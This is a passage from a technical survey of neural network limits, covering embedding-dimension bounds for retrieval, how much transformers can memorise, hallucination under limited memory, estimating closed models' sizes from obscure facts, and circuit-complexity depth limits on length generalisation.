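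The result on the test queries is evidence against a shortage of dimensions. Even with 32-dimensional vectors, the model trained on those queries put 98.4% of the relevant profiles in its top ten. The direct optimisation had also fitted all pairs of 46 documents into 12 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the much larger real models must have other weaknesses.

### Solutions written by hand

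Two replies from early 2026 generalize the objection. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) and *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) point out that about 2k dimensions are enough to retrieve every set of k documents, however many documents there are, and that five dimensions are enough for pairs.

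The solution can be written out. Number the documents and give document x the vector (1, x, x², x³, x⁴). For a query whose answers are documents a and b, use the coefficients of the polynomial

q(x) = −[(x − a)² − ¼] · [(x − b)² − ¼]

as the query vector. The inner product of the two vectors is then q(x). When x is a or b, one bracket is −¼ and the other is positive, so the score is positive. For every other document, both brackets are positive and the score is negative. This works for any number of documents, whereas the optimiser had reached its limit at 14 documents in five dimensions. The critical n was therefore a limit of the optimiser, at least if numbers can have unlimited precision.

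Computers store real numbers with limited precision. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a solution of this type with vectors of length 1. For pairs among 50,000 documents, its formula guarantees that scores clear the threshold by only about 7 × 10⁻²¹, while a standard 32-bit number has about seven significant digits. Weller and colleagues accept the theorem and make the same objection about precision. The five-dimensional solution shows that the geometry doesn't make retrieval impossible, but it needs too much precision to be used in a search engine.

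A practical solution needs a reasonable gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. Bangachev and colleagues prove that achieving the widest possible gap requires a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of documents and k is the number of results per query. This number grows slowly with n but almost in proportion to k.

The bound of 3,296 dimensions assumes a gap of 0.2. Wang and colleagues show that, when n is much larger than k, the gap can't exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. For k = 1,000 this limit is 0.032, so a gap of 0.2 is unattainable. Putting 0.032 into the same formula gives about 1,900 dimensions. That is still more than most web search systems use, so the concern remains for queries with a thousand results if every possible set of results must be retrievable.

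LIMIT has only two relevant results per query, and it has a simple solution that doesn't depend on extreme precision. The dataset contains 1,850 attributes, which are things a person can like, and a vector can have one coordinate for each, as S and colleagues note for data of this kind. A profile has a 1 for each thing the person likes and 0 elsewhere, and a query has a single 1. Each profile lists 48 attributes, so after scaling to length 1, a relevant profile scores 1/√48, or about 0.14, and every other profile scores 0. Weller and colleagues had built a model on nearly the same principle to check their dataset, and it scored 100%. Five of the six single-vector models they tested had at least 3,072 dimensions, more than the 1,850 this solution needs.

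### Why the optimiser stopped early

The original experiment used the InfoNCE loss, which compares the scores of relevant documents with those of all the others. Bangachev and colleagues repeated it for pairs using a sigmoid loss, which evaluates each combination of query and document separately. The number of dimensions needed stayed close to five almost regardless of the number of documents, whereas with InfoNCE it rose with the number of documents, as in the original experiment.

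Wang and colleagues went further by setting each query vector to the average of its two document vectors and optimising only the document vectors. The best solution under this restriction can't beat the best unrestricted one. Yet their optimiser fitted more documents into a given number of dimensions than the original, unrestricted search had, so that search must have missed better solutions.

Dimension can affect performance even when it isn't a strict limit. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) fits curves that predict retrieval performance from embedding dimension and model size. Scores on LIMIT also generally rose with dimension. In a simplified mathematical model by S and colleagues, irrelevant documents sometimes outscore relevant ones by chance, and more dimensions make this rarer. A single vector has to combine all the attributes of a profile, so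 long profiles increase this noise much more in single-vector models than in models with several vectors. A curve that rises with dimension therefore doesn't prove that a solution in fewer dimensions is impossible.

### Why similar training gave different results

S and colleagues also fine-tuned a single-vector model with 1,024 dimensions, training it on some of LIMIT's queries and testing it on the rest. The share of relevant profiles in the top ten rose from about 1% to 40%, a much better result than Weller and colleagues got. S and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar data was a major cause of the failure after all, since real documents are rarely long lists of unrelated items.

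Part of this gain may come from learning which profiles to put first, rather than how to match queries to profiles. Every answer in LIMIT comes from the same 46 profiles, and ranking those 46 first in random order would score 22% (10/46) in the top ten and 100% in the top 50. The fine-tuned model did score 100% in the top 50. In the top two, it scored 12.5%, compared with 4.3% for random order. It had therefore learned something about matching, but much less than you might infer from the figure of 40%.

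Models with several vectors per text learned the task easily. After fine-tuning, GTE-ModernColBERT found every relevant profile in its top two. When S and colleagues replaced the attributes with dissimilar single-token words, its score in the top two rose from 27% to 97% without fine-tuning. The same change raised the single-vector model's score only from 0.8% to 2.2%, so confusion between similar attributes was not its main problem.

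Fine-tuning also damaged the single-vector model's other abilities. On MS MARCO, a standard collection of web queries, the share of relevant passages that it ranked in its top 100 fell from 63% to 38%. The multi-vector model's share fell only from 83% to 82%.

### Is the query encoder the hard part?

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) keep the stored document vectors fixed and, for each query, search directly for a vector that ranks the relevant documents above all the others. The result is a lower bound on what a perfect query encoder, the part of the model that turns a query into a vector, could achieve with those document vectors.

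Across 20 datasets, including LIMIT, this bound was nearly always above 95%, even for a small model with 768 dimensions. The actual query encoders rarely exceeded 50% on new queries and often stayed below 25%. The clearest exception to the high bounds was a collection of COVID-19 research, where a typical query had 529 relevant documents. This fits the theory, which predicts that queries with many relevant documents need more dimensions.

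Fine-tuning usually fitted the training queries without helping much on new ones. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, the larger model found 98% of the relevant documents for training queries and 25% for new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training queries perfectly, but for new ones it ranked only 6.8% of the relevant profiles in the top two, little better than the 4.3% expected from ordering the 46 profiles at random. A model with several vectors scored 99.8% on the same new queries.

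These results make the number of dimensions an unlikely cause on most of the datasets, but they don't show that the query encoder is the only cause. Wang and colleagues prove that even random document vectors allow every set of k documents to be retrieved if the dimension exceeds a constant times k²·log n. Document vectors can therefore have a high bound even if they have no useful relation to meaning, which would make any query encoder hard to learn. Wikum and colleagues also note that their fine-tuning method may account for some of the gap.

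They support the idea with a proof about an artificial task, which can be pictured as a panel with P switches and a row of lamps. Each lamp lights up when an odd number of the switches in its hidden subset are up. The pattern of lamps determines which documents to retrieve. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the pattern exactly, by extending the stair-light formula to more switches. But a guess about a lamp's wiring that is wrong about one switch agrees with the lamp only half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong about every switch. Averages over the training examples therefore give almost no hint of how to improve a guess.

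Wikum and colleagues prove that any learner restricted to such averages needs exponentially many of them in P to do noticeably better than random retrieval. This restriction applies to gradient descent under some conditions on precision and batch size. A learner that can examine individual examples can instead treat the wiring as a system of linear equations and, with 100 switches, almost certainly solve it from 200 examples. The task is therefore within the network's capacity, even though one kind of training makes it practically impossible to learn. Nobody has shown that real queries have this structure.

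### A sound diagnosis

Weller and colleagues showed that strong search models failed at LIMIT, a very simple task, and that retrieving every possible set of results takes more dimensions as the sets get larger. They did not show that a lack of dimensions caused the failures. The solution with one coordinate per attribute rules out that cause for the larger models, and the high scores after training on the test queries make it unlikely for the smaller ones. The critics have not produced a single-vector encoder that learns LIMIT's matching rule from examples and applies it reliably to new queries.

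The best current diagnosis is that single-vector models fail to learn a matching rule that generalises, and that unfamiliar documents make the problem worse. An engineer facing queries like those in LIMIT should try word matching or several vectors per text before increasing the vector length.

Some other search tasks do have a capacity limit. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of tasks and proves that single vectors must grow exponentially to rank every relevant document above the irrelevant ones, while several vectors per text need only grow polynomially. On the paper's ANDOR benchmark, fine-tuning barely improved single-vector models but greatly improved multi-vector models. Without the proof, poor results after fine-tuning would not have established a capacity limit, since LIMIT gives similar results but has no such limit.

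A good first test for an unfamiliar search task is to search directly for query vectors. If the search finds good vectors but the trained encoder fails on its own training queries, the most likely problem is the encoder's capacity or its optimisation. If the encoder succeeds on those queries but fails on new ones, it has not generalised. If the search itself fails, the evaluator should repeat it with a different loss and then optimise the document vectors too before concluding that the dimension is too small, since poor document vectors can cause the same failure.

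## Measuring how much a model can store

A network can have the right architecture for a task and still be unable to store everything it should remember. The random-label test shows whether a network can store one particular dataset, and repeating it with larger and larger datasets shows the network's total capacity. This capacity is usually measured in bits per weight, which most papers call bits per parameter.

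### A saturation test

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the storage of small transformers in five steps.

1. Generate random sequences. Each of theirs had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence carries 704.
2. Train a new network on the sequences until it stops improving.
3. Count the stored bits. If the network gives the correct token a probability p, it has stored 11 + log₂ p bits about that token. Add these up over the whole dataset.
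4. Repeat with more sequences until the total stops rising.
5. Divide the highest total by the number of weights.

A network that has stored nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, which scores zero bits. Giving the correct token a probability of ½ scores 10 bits, and a probability of 1 scores the full 11. The tokens have to be random so that the network can beat chance only by storing them. It could predict ordinary text better than chance from grammar alone.

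One of the networks had four layers and 1.06 million weights. The amount it stored levelled off at 3.75 million bits, or about 3.5 bits per weight, which is enough for roughly 5,300 sequences. Each weight occupied 16 bits, so the network used about 22% of its raw storage. The average across all the shapes tested was 3.51 bits per weight. Switching to 32-bit weights raised the average only to 3.83, so counting the bits in the weights greatly overstates how much a trained network stores.

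A plateau can also mean that training ended too early. Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so each sequence appeared about 128,000 times in a dataset of 16,000 sequences but 256 times in one of 8 million. The total amount stored was lower for the largest datasets, and they expected longer training to raise it.

Networks also learn more slowly as they fill up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that a small transformer needed roughly 12·e^(11.1f) passes through the data to memorise random labels, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the labels take up. That is about 37 passes when the labels take up 10% of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they take up 50%. An evaluator who sees the amount stored level off should therefore train for several times longer and check that it stays the same. Even then, the result is a lower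 bound, because the network might store more with better training.

### Why the estimates differ

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with 1 million to 500 million weights on invented biographies instead of random tokens, showing them each piece of knowledge 1,000 times. None stored more than 2.3 bits per weight. Each appearance of a fact counts as one exposure, so a single pass through an encyclopedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States 1,000 times and to an obscure village once.

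In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) summarise Allen-Zhu and Li's result as about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures and 1 bit after 100. In their own experiments, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a set. The facts were random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France", and each could appear up to 40,000 times in training.

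| Study | What the network stored | Conditions | Bits per weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 16-bit weights, a million training steps | 3.5 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | Up to 40,000 exposures, extensive tuning | 2.0 to 2.2 for the larger sets |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures | About 2 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented biographies | 100 exposures | About 1 |
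| Song and Ye | One random label per short sequence | About 5,600 to 20,700 weights, strong regularisation | 0.8 |

The number of exposures is the best-tested reason for the differences. Regularisation probably explains much of Song and Ye's low figure. They used heavy weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Weight decay had also stopped AlexNet from learning random labels in the earlier experiments. But Song and Ye also used tiny networks and a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

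The studies also differ in what they count as stored. Morris and colleagues give partial credit when a network makes the right token more likely, while Basareh and colleagues count a set of facts only if the network's top answer is right for every one.

Basareh and colleagues report that the width d needed for N facts grows only logarithmically:

d = 2.756·ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

Going from 6,240 facts to 49,920 raises the required width from about 14 to about 20. The formula leaves out the embedding table, which holds one vector for every name, so storage looks far more efficient than a fixed number of bits per weight would allow. At 49,920 facts, the table contains 99% of the weights, and it grows in proportion to the number of names. Counting all the weights brings the result back to about 2 bits per weight.

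Another experiment in the paper kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of names. With 9,216 names and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 144 names and 64 relations, the table was much smaller and the network needed a width of about 46. By the paper's formula for the number of weights, these networks stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per weight, respectively.

Poor tuning can also change both a model's measured capacity and how that capacity appears to grow with width. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, the required width grew roughly as the 0.75th power of the number of facts instead of logarithmically.

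None of these figures converts directly into a number of real facts. Real facts have regularities, such as "if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling", and well-tuned networks needed less width for triples with such regularities. Many real facts also appear far fewer than 100 times in the training text, so even 1 bit per weight may be too high an estimate for them.

### What happens when the store fills

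Morris and colleagues repeated their measurements with web text, which has patterns to learn. The network memorised small datasets entirely and did poorly on new text. As the dataset approached the network's capacity, the loss on new text rose. Once the dataset exceeded the capacity, that loss fell quickly and the network retained less about each passage. This is the double-descent curve again, with the amount of data changing instead of the size of the network. They propose that a full network has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns.

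Large language models are far past this point. The model with 8 billion weights in the earlier example had a predicted loss of 2.022 per token, or about 2.9 bits. Over 15 trillion training tokens, the part of the text the model could not predict comes to about 44 trillion bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can store 29 billion bits, or about 1/1,500 of that amount.

A model can complete a training passage correctly without having memorised it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large, deduplicated datasets, they could extract training passages about as often as passages the models had never seen, so they attributed the correct completions to generalisation.

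Song and Ye show that a network can generalise without being filled to capacity. They studied grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right long before it succeeds on new ones. Their task was division modulo a prime number p. For instance, when p = 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

For p = 113, training on half of all possible questions gives 6,328 examples, whose labels carry about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per weight, memorising them should take about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that answered both the training questions and new ones correctly were slightly smaller than that, so they had learned something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger networks had room for the list but still generalised without delay, and grokking became consistent only at larger sizes still.

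Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the training data and finding the rule. Larger networks memorise much faster, and above a certain size they memorise faster than they find the rule. Song and Ye measured the two speeds separately, using random labels to measure memorisation. Across ten primes, the size at which the speeds crossed closely tracked the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. A large network that fits its training data perfectly but does poorly on new inputs may therefore need only more training, and a smaller network that generalises at once may still have spare capacity.

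### Why a full store produces confident falsehoods

Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that, in an idealised setting, the most efficient use of limited memory is to accept some false claims as confidently as true ones. A model that is short of storage may therefore not forget facts or become less sure of them.

Suppose a model has to recognise a random set of valid 15-letter codes. It gives every possible code a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the code is valid. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores for valid codes and μ_N the distribution for invalid ones. When there are many valid codes but they make up only a tiny fraction of all possible codes, the memory needed per valid code is

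KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(s) · log₂[μ_K(s)/μ_N(s)],

where the sum runs over the possible scores s. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The theorem works in both directions: no model can use less memory for given score distributions, and some method comes arbitrarily close to this minimum.

In the simplest case, the model gives only two scores, accept and reject. If it accepts every valid code and a share ε of the invalid ones, the formula gives log₂(1/ε) bits per valid code. Someone who knows nothing else about a valid code can use the model to rule out all but a share of about ε of the possible strings. Narrowing the possibilities by a factor of 1/ε provides log₂(1/ε) bits, which must come from the model's memory.

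If the model also rejects a share δ of the valid codes, the cost becomes

(1 − δ)·log₂[(1 − δ)/ε] + δ·log₂[δ/(1 − ε)].

| Valid codes accepted | Invalid codes accepted | Bits per valid code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| 100% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 1% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 1% | 2.3 |

With 3 bits per code, a model that accepts every valid code must also accept one invalid code in eight. It can reduce this rate to 1% only by rejecting many valid codes. To accept no invalid codes, it would have to store the whole list. For 15,145 valid codes, as in Guo and Li's experiments, that takes about 58 bits per code, and the number of bits needed per code rises without limit as the number of possible codes grows.

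When the model gives a confidence score s, training usually applies a logarithmic loss of −ln s for a valid code and −ln(1 − s) for an invalid one. Guo and Li prove that the best solution then gives the same high score to every valid code and some invalid codes, and zero to the rest. With 3 bits per code and an average loss of 0.105 on valid codes, every valid code and one in eight invalid codes score 0.9.

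If all the valid codes score 0.9, the memory needed depends only on how many invalid codes also score 0.9. Giving every other invalid code a score of zero lowers the loss and takes no extra memory, so intermediate scores would have no benefit. The false acceptances therefore score the same as the valid codes, and no confidence threshold can remove them without also removing every valid code.

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training two-layer transformers with 8,767 to 33,085 weights on random codes. As predicted, some invalid codes received the same high scores as valid ones. The networks used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the losses they reached, and stored about 2 bits per weight. Giving valid codes more importance in training improved recall but sharply increased false acceptances. When valid codes had little importance, the scores for both valid and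 invalid codes spread out more than the theory predicts, which Guo and Li attribute to the architecture and output function.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, to recognise 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The results were within 14% to 22% of the minimum, but the model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added weight. A model can therefore have much less room for a particular set of facts than one would estimate from a general figure of 2 or 3.6 bits per weight.

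The theorem assumes a closed world, in which every claim outside the set of known facts is false. The model therefore never has to guess about a true fact it hasn't seen, and any remaining errors come from limited memory. In the experiments, the training data also included false claims labeled as false. Ordinary language-model training has no such list of falsehoods, and real claims follow patterns that random codes lack. Guo and Li show that limited memory is enough to produce confident falsehoods, but they do not show what share of a deployed model's errors it causes.

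### Rival explanations of hallucination

Kalai and colleagues offer two explanations of hallucination, the confident statement of plausible falsehoods, that don't depend on storage. (Their bound for models that are too limited to judge answers correctly does depend on capacity.)

The first is the result about facts that appear only once in the training text. It builds on an old statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate. The share of birthdays mentioned only once in a text is about the same as the share of birthdays in new text of the same kind that a model trained on the first text has never seen. A model trained to imitate the text will still produce dates for those people. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

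The second is test grading that rewards guesses over "I don't know". Developers who select models for their benchmark scores will therefore favour those that guess.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on facts of varying obscurity. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to answer a hard question correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining 98% to 99% of the time. The small versions of GPT-5 did so 3% to 4% of the time. Limited storage can explain why a model lacks a fact, but such a large difference in how often models guess is more likely to come from their later training.

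The explanations predict different effects from the same remedies.

| Cause of the falsehoods | What should help | What should do little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full store | More weights, extra training on the facts, or looking them up | A stricter confidence threshold, which also rejects true facts |
| Facts missing from the training text or seen once | Text that contains the facts, or looking them up | More weights |
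| Grading that rewards guesses | Training that penalises wrong answers more than "I don't know" | More weights or more text |

An evaluator who can search the training text should choose facts that appear hundreds of times, penalise wrong answers, and compare two sizes of the same model. If only the larger model answers correctly, missing data and grading are unlikely to explain the smaller model's failure. Limited storage is the most likely cause, but larger networks also memorise faster, so the smaller model might have learned the facts with more exposures.

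### Estimating a closed model's size from obscure facts

Developers of closed models often don't disclose how many weights their models have. Li's method, first published in April 2026, estimates the number without access to the weights. If storage per weight is roughly constant, a model that knows more obscure facts should have more weights.

The test has 1,400 questions about facts such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations. Li used six reference models to sort the questions into seven levels of difficulty. A question belongs to the third level, for example, if the third-smallest reference model answers it correctly and the second-smallest doesn't. The hardest level contains questions that none of the six could answer.

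Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points. This line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. StepFun's Step-3.7 Flash scored 66.7%, which corresponds to about 470 billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, 15.9 points more, so its estimated size is ten times as large, about 4.7 trillion weights.

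To check the accuracy, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so the range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion weights.

The first version had estimated GPT-5.5's size at a much larger 9.7 trillion parameters. An independent review, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found two major problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several people or places shared a name. The scoring also subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, which the reviewed paper said it didn't do.

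Small models guess wrongly more often, so raising negative scores to zero raised their scores the most. This flattened the line relating score to size, so that 10 extra points meant 4.8 times as many weights instead of 2.3 times. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion weights, which the reviewers did not consider reliable either.

Li replied that other reasonable choices of scoring rule and reference models gave between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes the penalty and 89 flawed questions and reports ranges. For GPT-5.5, the reviewers' estimate is at the very bottom of the revised range, which doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of scoring rule.

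Several other weaknesses remain:

- **Refusals** count as ignorance. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 890 billion weights for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Such estimates are best read as lower bounds.
- **Few large models** have known sizes. Only two of the calibration points lie above about 1 trillion weights, so estimates for the largest closed models are mostly extrapolation.
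- **Sorting the questions with reference models** inflates those models' scores. Li excludes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from the estimates for this reason.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates of their absolute size. Among open models of the same size, Li found almost no improvement in factual recall between 2023 and 2026, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. The reviewers confirmed the recall result in every check they ran on the first version's data. Better training has therefore improved models' reasoning much more than their ability to store obscure facts.

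For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, the method also showed that the total number of weights predicted factual recall better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). An evaluator who knows only how fast such a model runs or how much it costs to run could therefore badly underestimate how much it stores.

Wrong answers can show whether two closed models are related. In Li's comparisons, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the rare-fact questions that both got wrong. The median for pairs of models from different companies was zero. If a new model repeats many of the mistakes made by a model that an evaluator has already tested, the two probably share weights and have a similar store of facts. These comparisons often rest on only a few dozen shared mistakes, so a match is a reason to investigate rather than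 proof.

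## Working out depth limits from the architecture

A limit on a network's sequential steps follows from its architecture alone, whereas measuring how much it can store takes at least one training run. A 60-layer transformer applies 60 layers to each token, whether the input has ten tokens or a million. If a task needs more sequential steps as its inputs grow, 60 layers may be too few beyond some input length.

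How many steps must happen in sequence depends on the task. Many tasks that people do one step at a time can also be done in parallel, with far fewer sequential steps. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a task needs, uses circuits to describe the difference.

### Circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹

A Boolean circuit consists of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each gate takes bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

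A circuit handles inputs of only one length, n, so theorists study how the depth has to grow with n. In the two classes of task that matter here, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example as n² or n³.

- **TC⁰** contains the tasks that circuits can do at a constant depth. Their gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which put out 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1.
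- **NC¹** contains the tasks that circuits can do at a depth proportional to log n, with at most two inputs per gate.

Every task in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because a tree of two-input gates can replace each large gate. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains more tasks, but nobody has proved it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) calls this a 40-year-old open problem.

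William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass is in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Roughly, this is because each layer consists of sums, products and simple functions, which constant-depth circuits can compute, and the number of layers doesn't change with the input. David Chiang extended the result in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) to far higher precision than any practical computer uses.

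Merrill and Sabharwal see the limit as a consequence of parallelism. Engineers designed transformers so that thousands of processors could work on them at once, and a network that suits such hardware can't also have long chains of steps that each depend on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits in any other architecture that developers can train at the same scale.

### Following swaps of five objects

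Suppose five books, A to E, stand on a shelf, and a list of instructions says which positions to swap.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

Following n swaps one by one takes n steps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps without looking at the books. For instance, the last two swaps in the table together always put the books from positions 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3 in that order. A network can combine swaps 1 and 2 while it combines 3 and 4, then merge the results in pairs until one remains. This takes log₂ n rounds (three for eight swaps, ten for 1,024), so the task is in NC¹.

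David Barrington showed in 1989 that any task in NC¹ reduces to tracking a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Tracking the books through their swaps is therefore as hard as any task in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track arbitrarily many swaps in a single forward pass.

To track the order of two objects, it's enough to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Rearrangements of three or four objects also break down into counting steps of this kind, and constant-depth transformers can represent them. Five is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements don't break down this way.

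*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) gives an example from language, evaluating nested statements such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false". From the inside out, "not false" is true, "both true and true" is true, and "either true or false" is true. With unlimited nesting, this task is also as hard as anything in NC¹. Wei uses this to explain results on a benchmark of unfamiliar sentence structures, where transformers scored 40.6% and systems with built-in grammar rules scored 70.8%. But the benchmark nests phrases at most 12 deep, and the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer that handles 12 levels or any other fixed number. The low scores more likely reflect what the transformers learned than a limit on what they could represent.

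The same caution applies to the books. If one round of pairing took six layers, a 60-layer transformer could complete ten rounds and follow 1,024 swaps. If a round took one layer, the same model could follow 2⁶⁰ swaps. The theorem shows that a limit exists but not where it is. A deep model that loses track after 20 swaps has probably not reached that limit.

### Right at training lengths, wrong beyond them

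In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Bingbin Liu and colleagues called solutions like the pairing method "shortcuts" because these solutions need far fewer layers than the input has steps. (The misleading features in the blond-hair experiment are shortcuts in a different sense.) A shortcut can be exact at every length, but training may find one that works only for the lengths in the training data.

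A lamp starts off and has a single button that switches it on or off. After t presses, the lamp is on if t is odd. A transformer can obtain t in one layer through attention, the operation that combines information from all earlier tokens at once. The rest of the network then has to determine whether t is odd or even. The stair-light formula, 1 − 2·ReLU(t) + 4·ReLU(t − 1), does this for up to two presses, with a negative result meaning "on". For t = 3 it gives 3, which wrongly means "off". The result keeps rising with t, so the network outputs "off" for every larger t and is wrong whenever t is odd. Adding hidden units extends the zigzag. With 50 units, the network is right for every number of presses up to 50 and then outputs "off" for every larger number.

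A tester who tried at most 50 presses would find no errors. With longer sequences, accuracy would drop to about one half, because the training data contained nothing to distinguish the exact rule from the zigzag. A lack of layers isn't the cause, since a constant-depth transformer can represent the exact rule.

A larger network doesn't necessarily handle longer inputs better. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed on 20-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, models could add 60-digit ones. The length of the training examples mattered much more than their number, which made little difference beyond a certain point.

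### A programming language for what transformers learn

Circuit classes poorly predict which tasks transformers will get right at new lengths. One example is tracking whether a lamp is on when it has an "on" button, an "off" button and many buttons that do nothing. The answer depends only on which working button someone pressed last. In circuit terms this is easier than the single-button lamp, because it doesn't need majority gates. Yet transformers have failed at long versions of it. They do much better at deciding whether a text contains more a's than b's, which constant-depth circuits can't do without majority gates.

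C-RASP is a small programming language designed to match transformers more closely. A program reads a sequence of symbols and answers yes or no at each position. It can do only three things:

- count the positions so far at which some condition holds,
- compare a weighted sum of such counts with a fixed number,
- combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

An attention layer does something close to counting over all earlier positions, and counts within counts correspond to additional layers. The following program checks whether brackets match and are nested at most four deep.

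1. At each position, subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones, and check that the result is between 0 and 4.
2. Count the positions at which check 1 fails.
3. Answer "yes" at the end if that count is zero and the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

For "())(", the totals are equal, but after the third symbol the difference is −1, so the answer is "no". Step 2 counts positions that themselves depend on counts, so the program has a depth of two.

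Neither lamp has a C-RASP program. For the single button, a program can count the presses but can compare the count only with a fixed list of numbers, much as with the zigzag. For the two working buttons, the totals don't show which was pressed last.

Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that transformers trained in an idealised way generalise to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. The proof doesn't cover ordinary training, so experiments have to test whether it behaves similarly. Until 2026 it was also hard to tell which tasks have such a program, because failing to write one doesn't prove that none exists.

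### Deciding in advance which tasks will generalise

In August 2026, Yang, Veseli and colleagues solved this problem for regular languages, the tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. Their algorithm takes a description of the machine and decides whether a C-RASP program exists for the same task. Roughly, it removes from the machine whatever a counter can track, then tries another counter on what is left. A program exists if this eventually leaves nothing, but not if it leaves something that no further counter can reduce. The running time is polynomial in the size of the machine's algebraic description.

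The algorithm can separate tasks that look almost identical. One task is to recognise strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", in any order and number. The other uses "ab" and "aabb". Transformers' accuracy on longer strings differed sharply between the two, and earlier theories couldn't explain why.

Only the task with "bbaa" has a C-RASP program. The difference lies in how the balance, the number of a's so far minus the number of b's, can move in each task. In the task with "bbaa", every dip below zero must reach −2 exactly once. A program can check this whenever the balance returns to zero, by comparing how often it has fallen to −1 with how often it has fallen to −2. In the task with "aabb", a rise above zero may reach 2 once or not at all. A program can't enforce this with totals, because the forbidden string "aababb" reaches 2 twice, but putting "ab" before it gives the same totals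 as two correct "aabb" blocks. In both "abaababb" and "aabbaabb", the balance rises to 1 twice and to 2 twice.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages. For each one, they trained small transformers to predict the machine's state after every symbol, using 10,000 strings of at most 50 symbols, and then tested them on strings of up to 500 symbols. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program, but it fell rapidly on the others, usually soon after 50 symbols.

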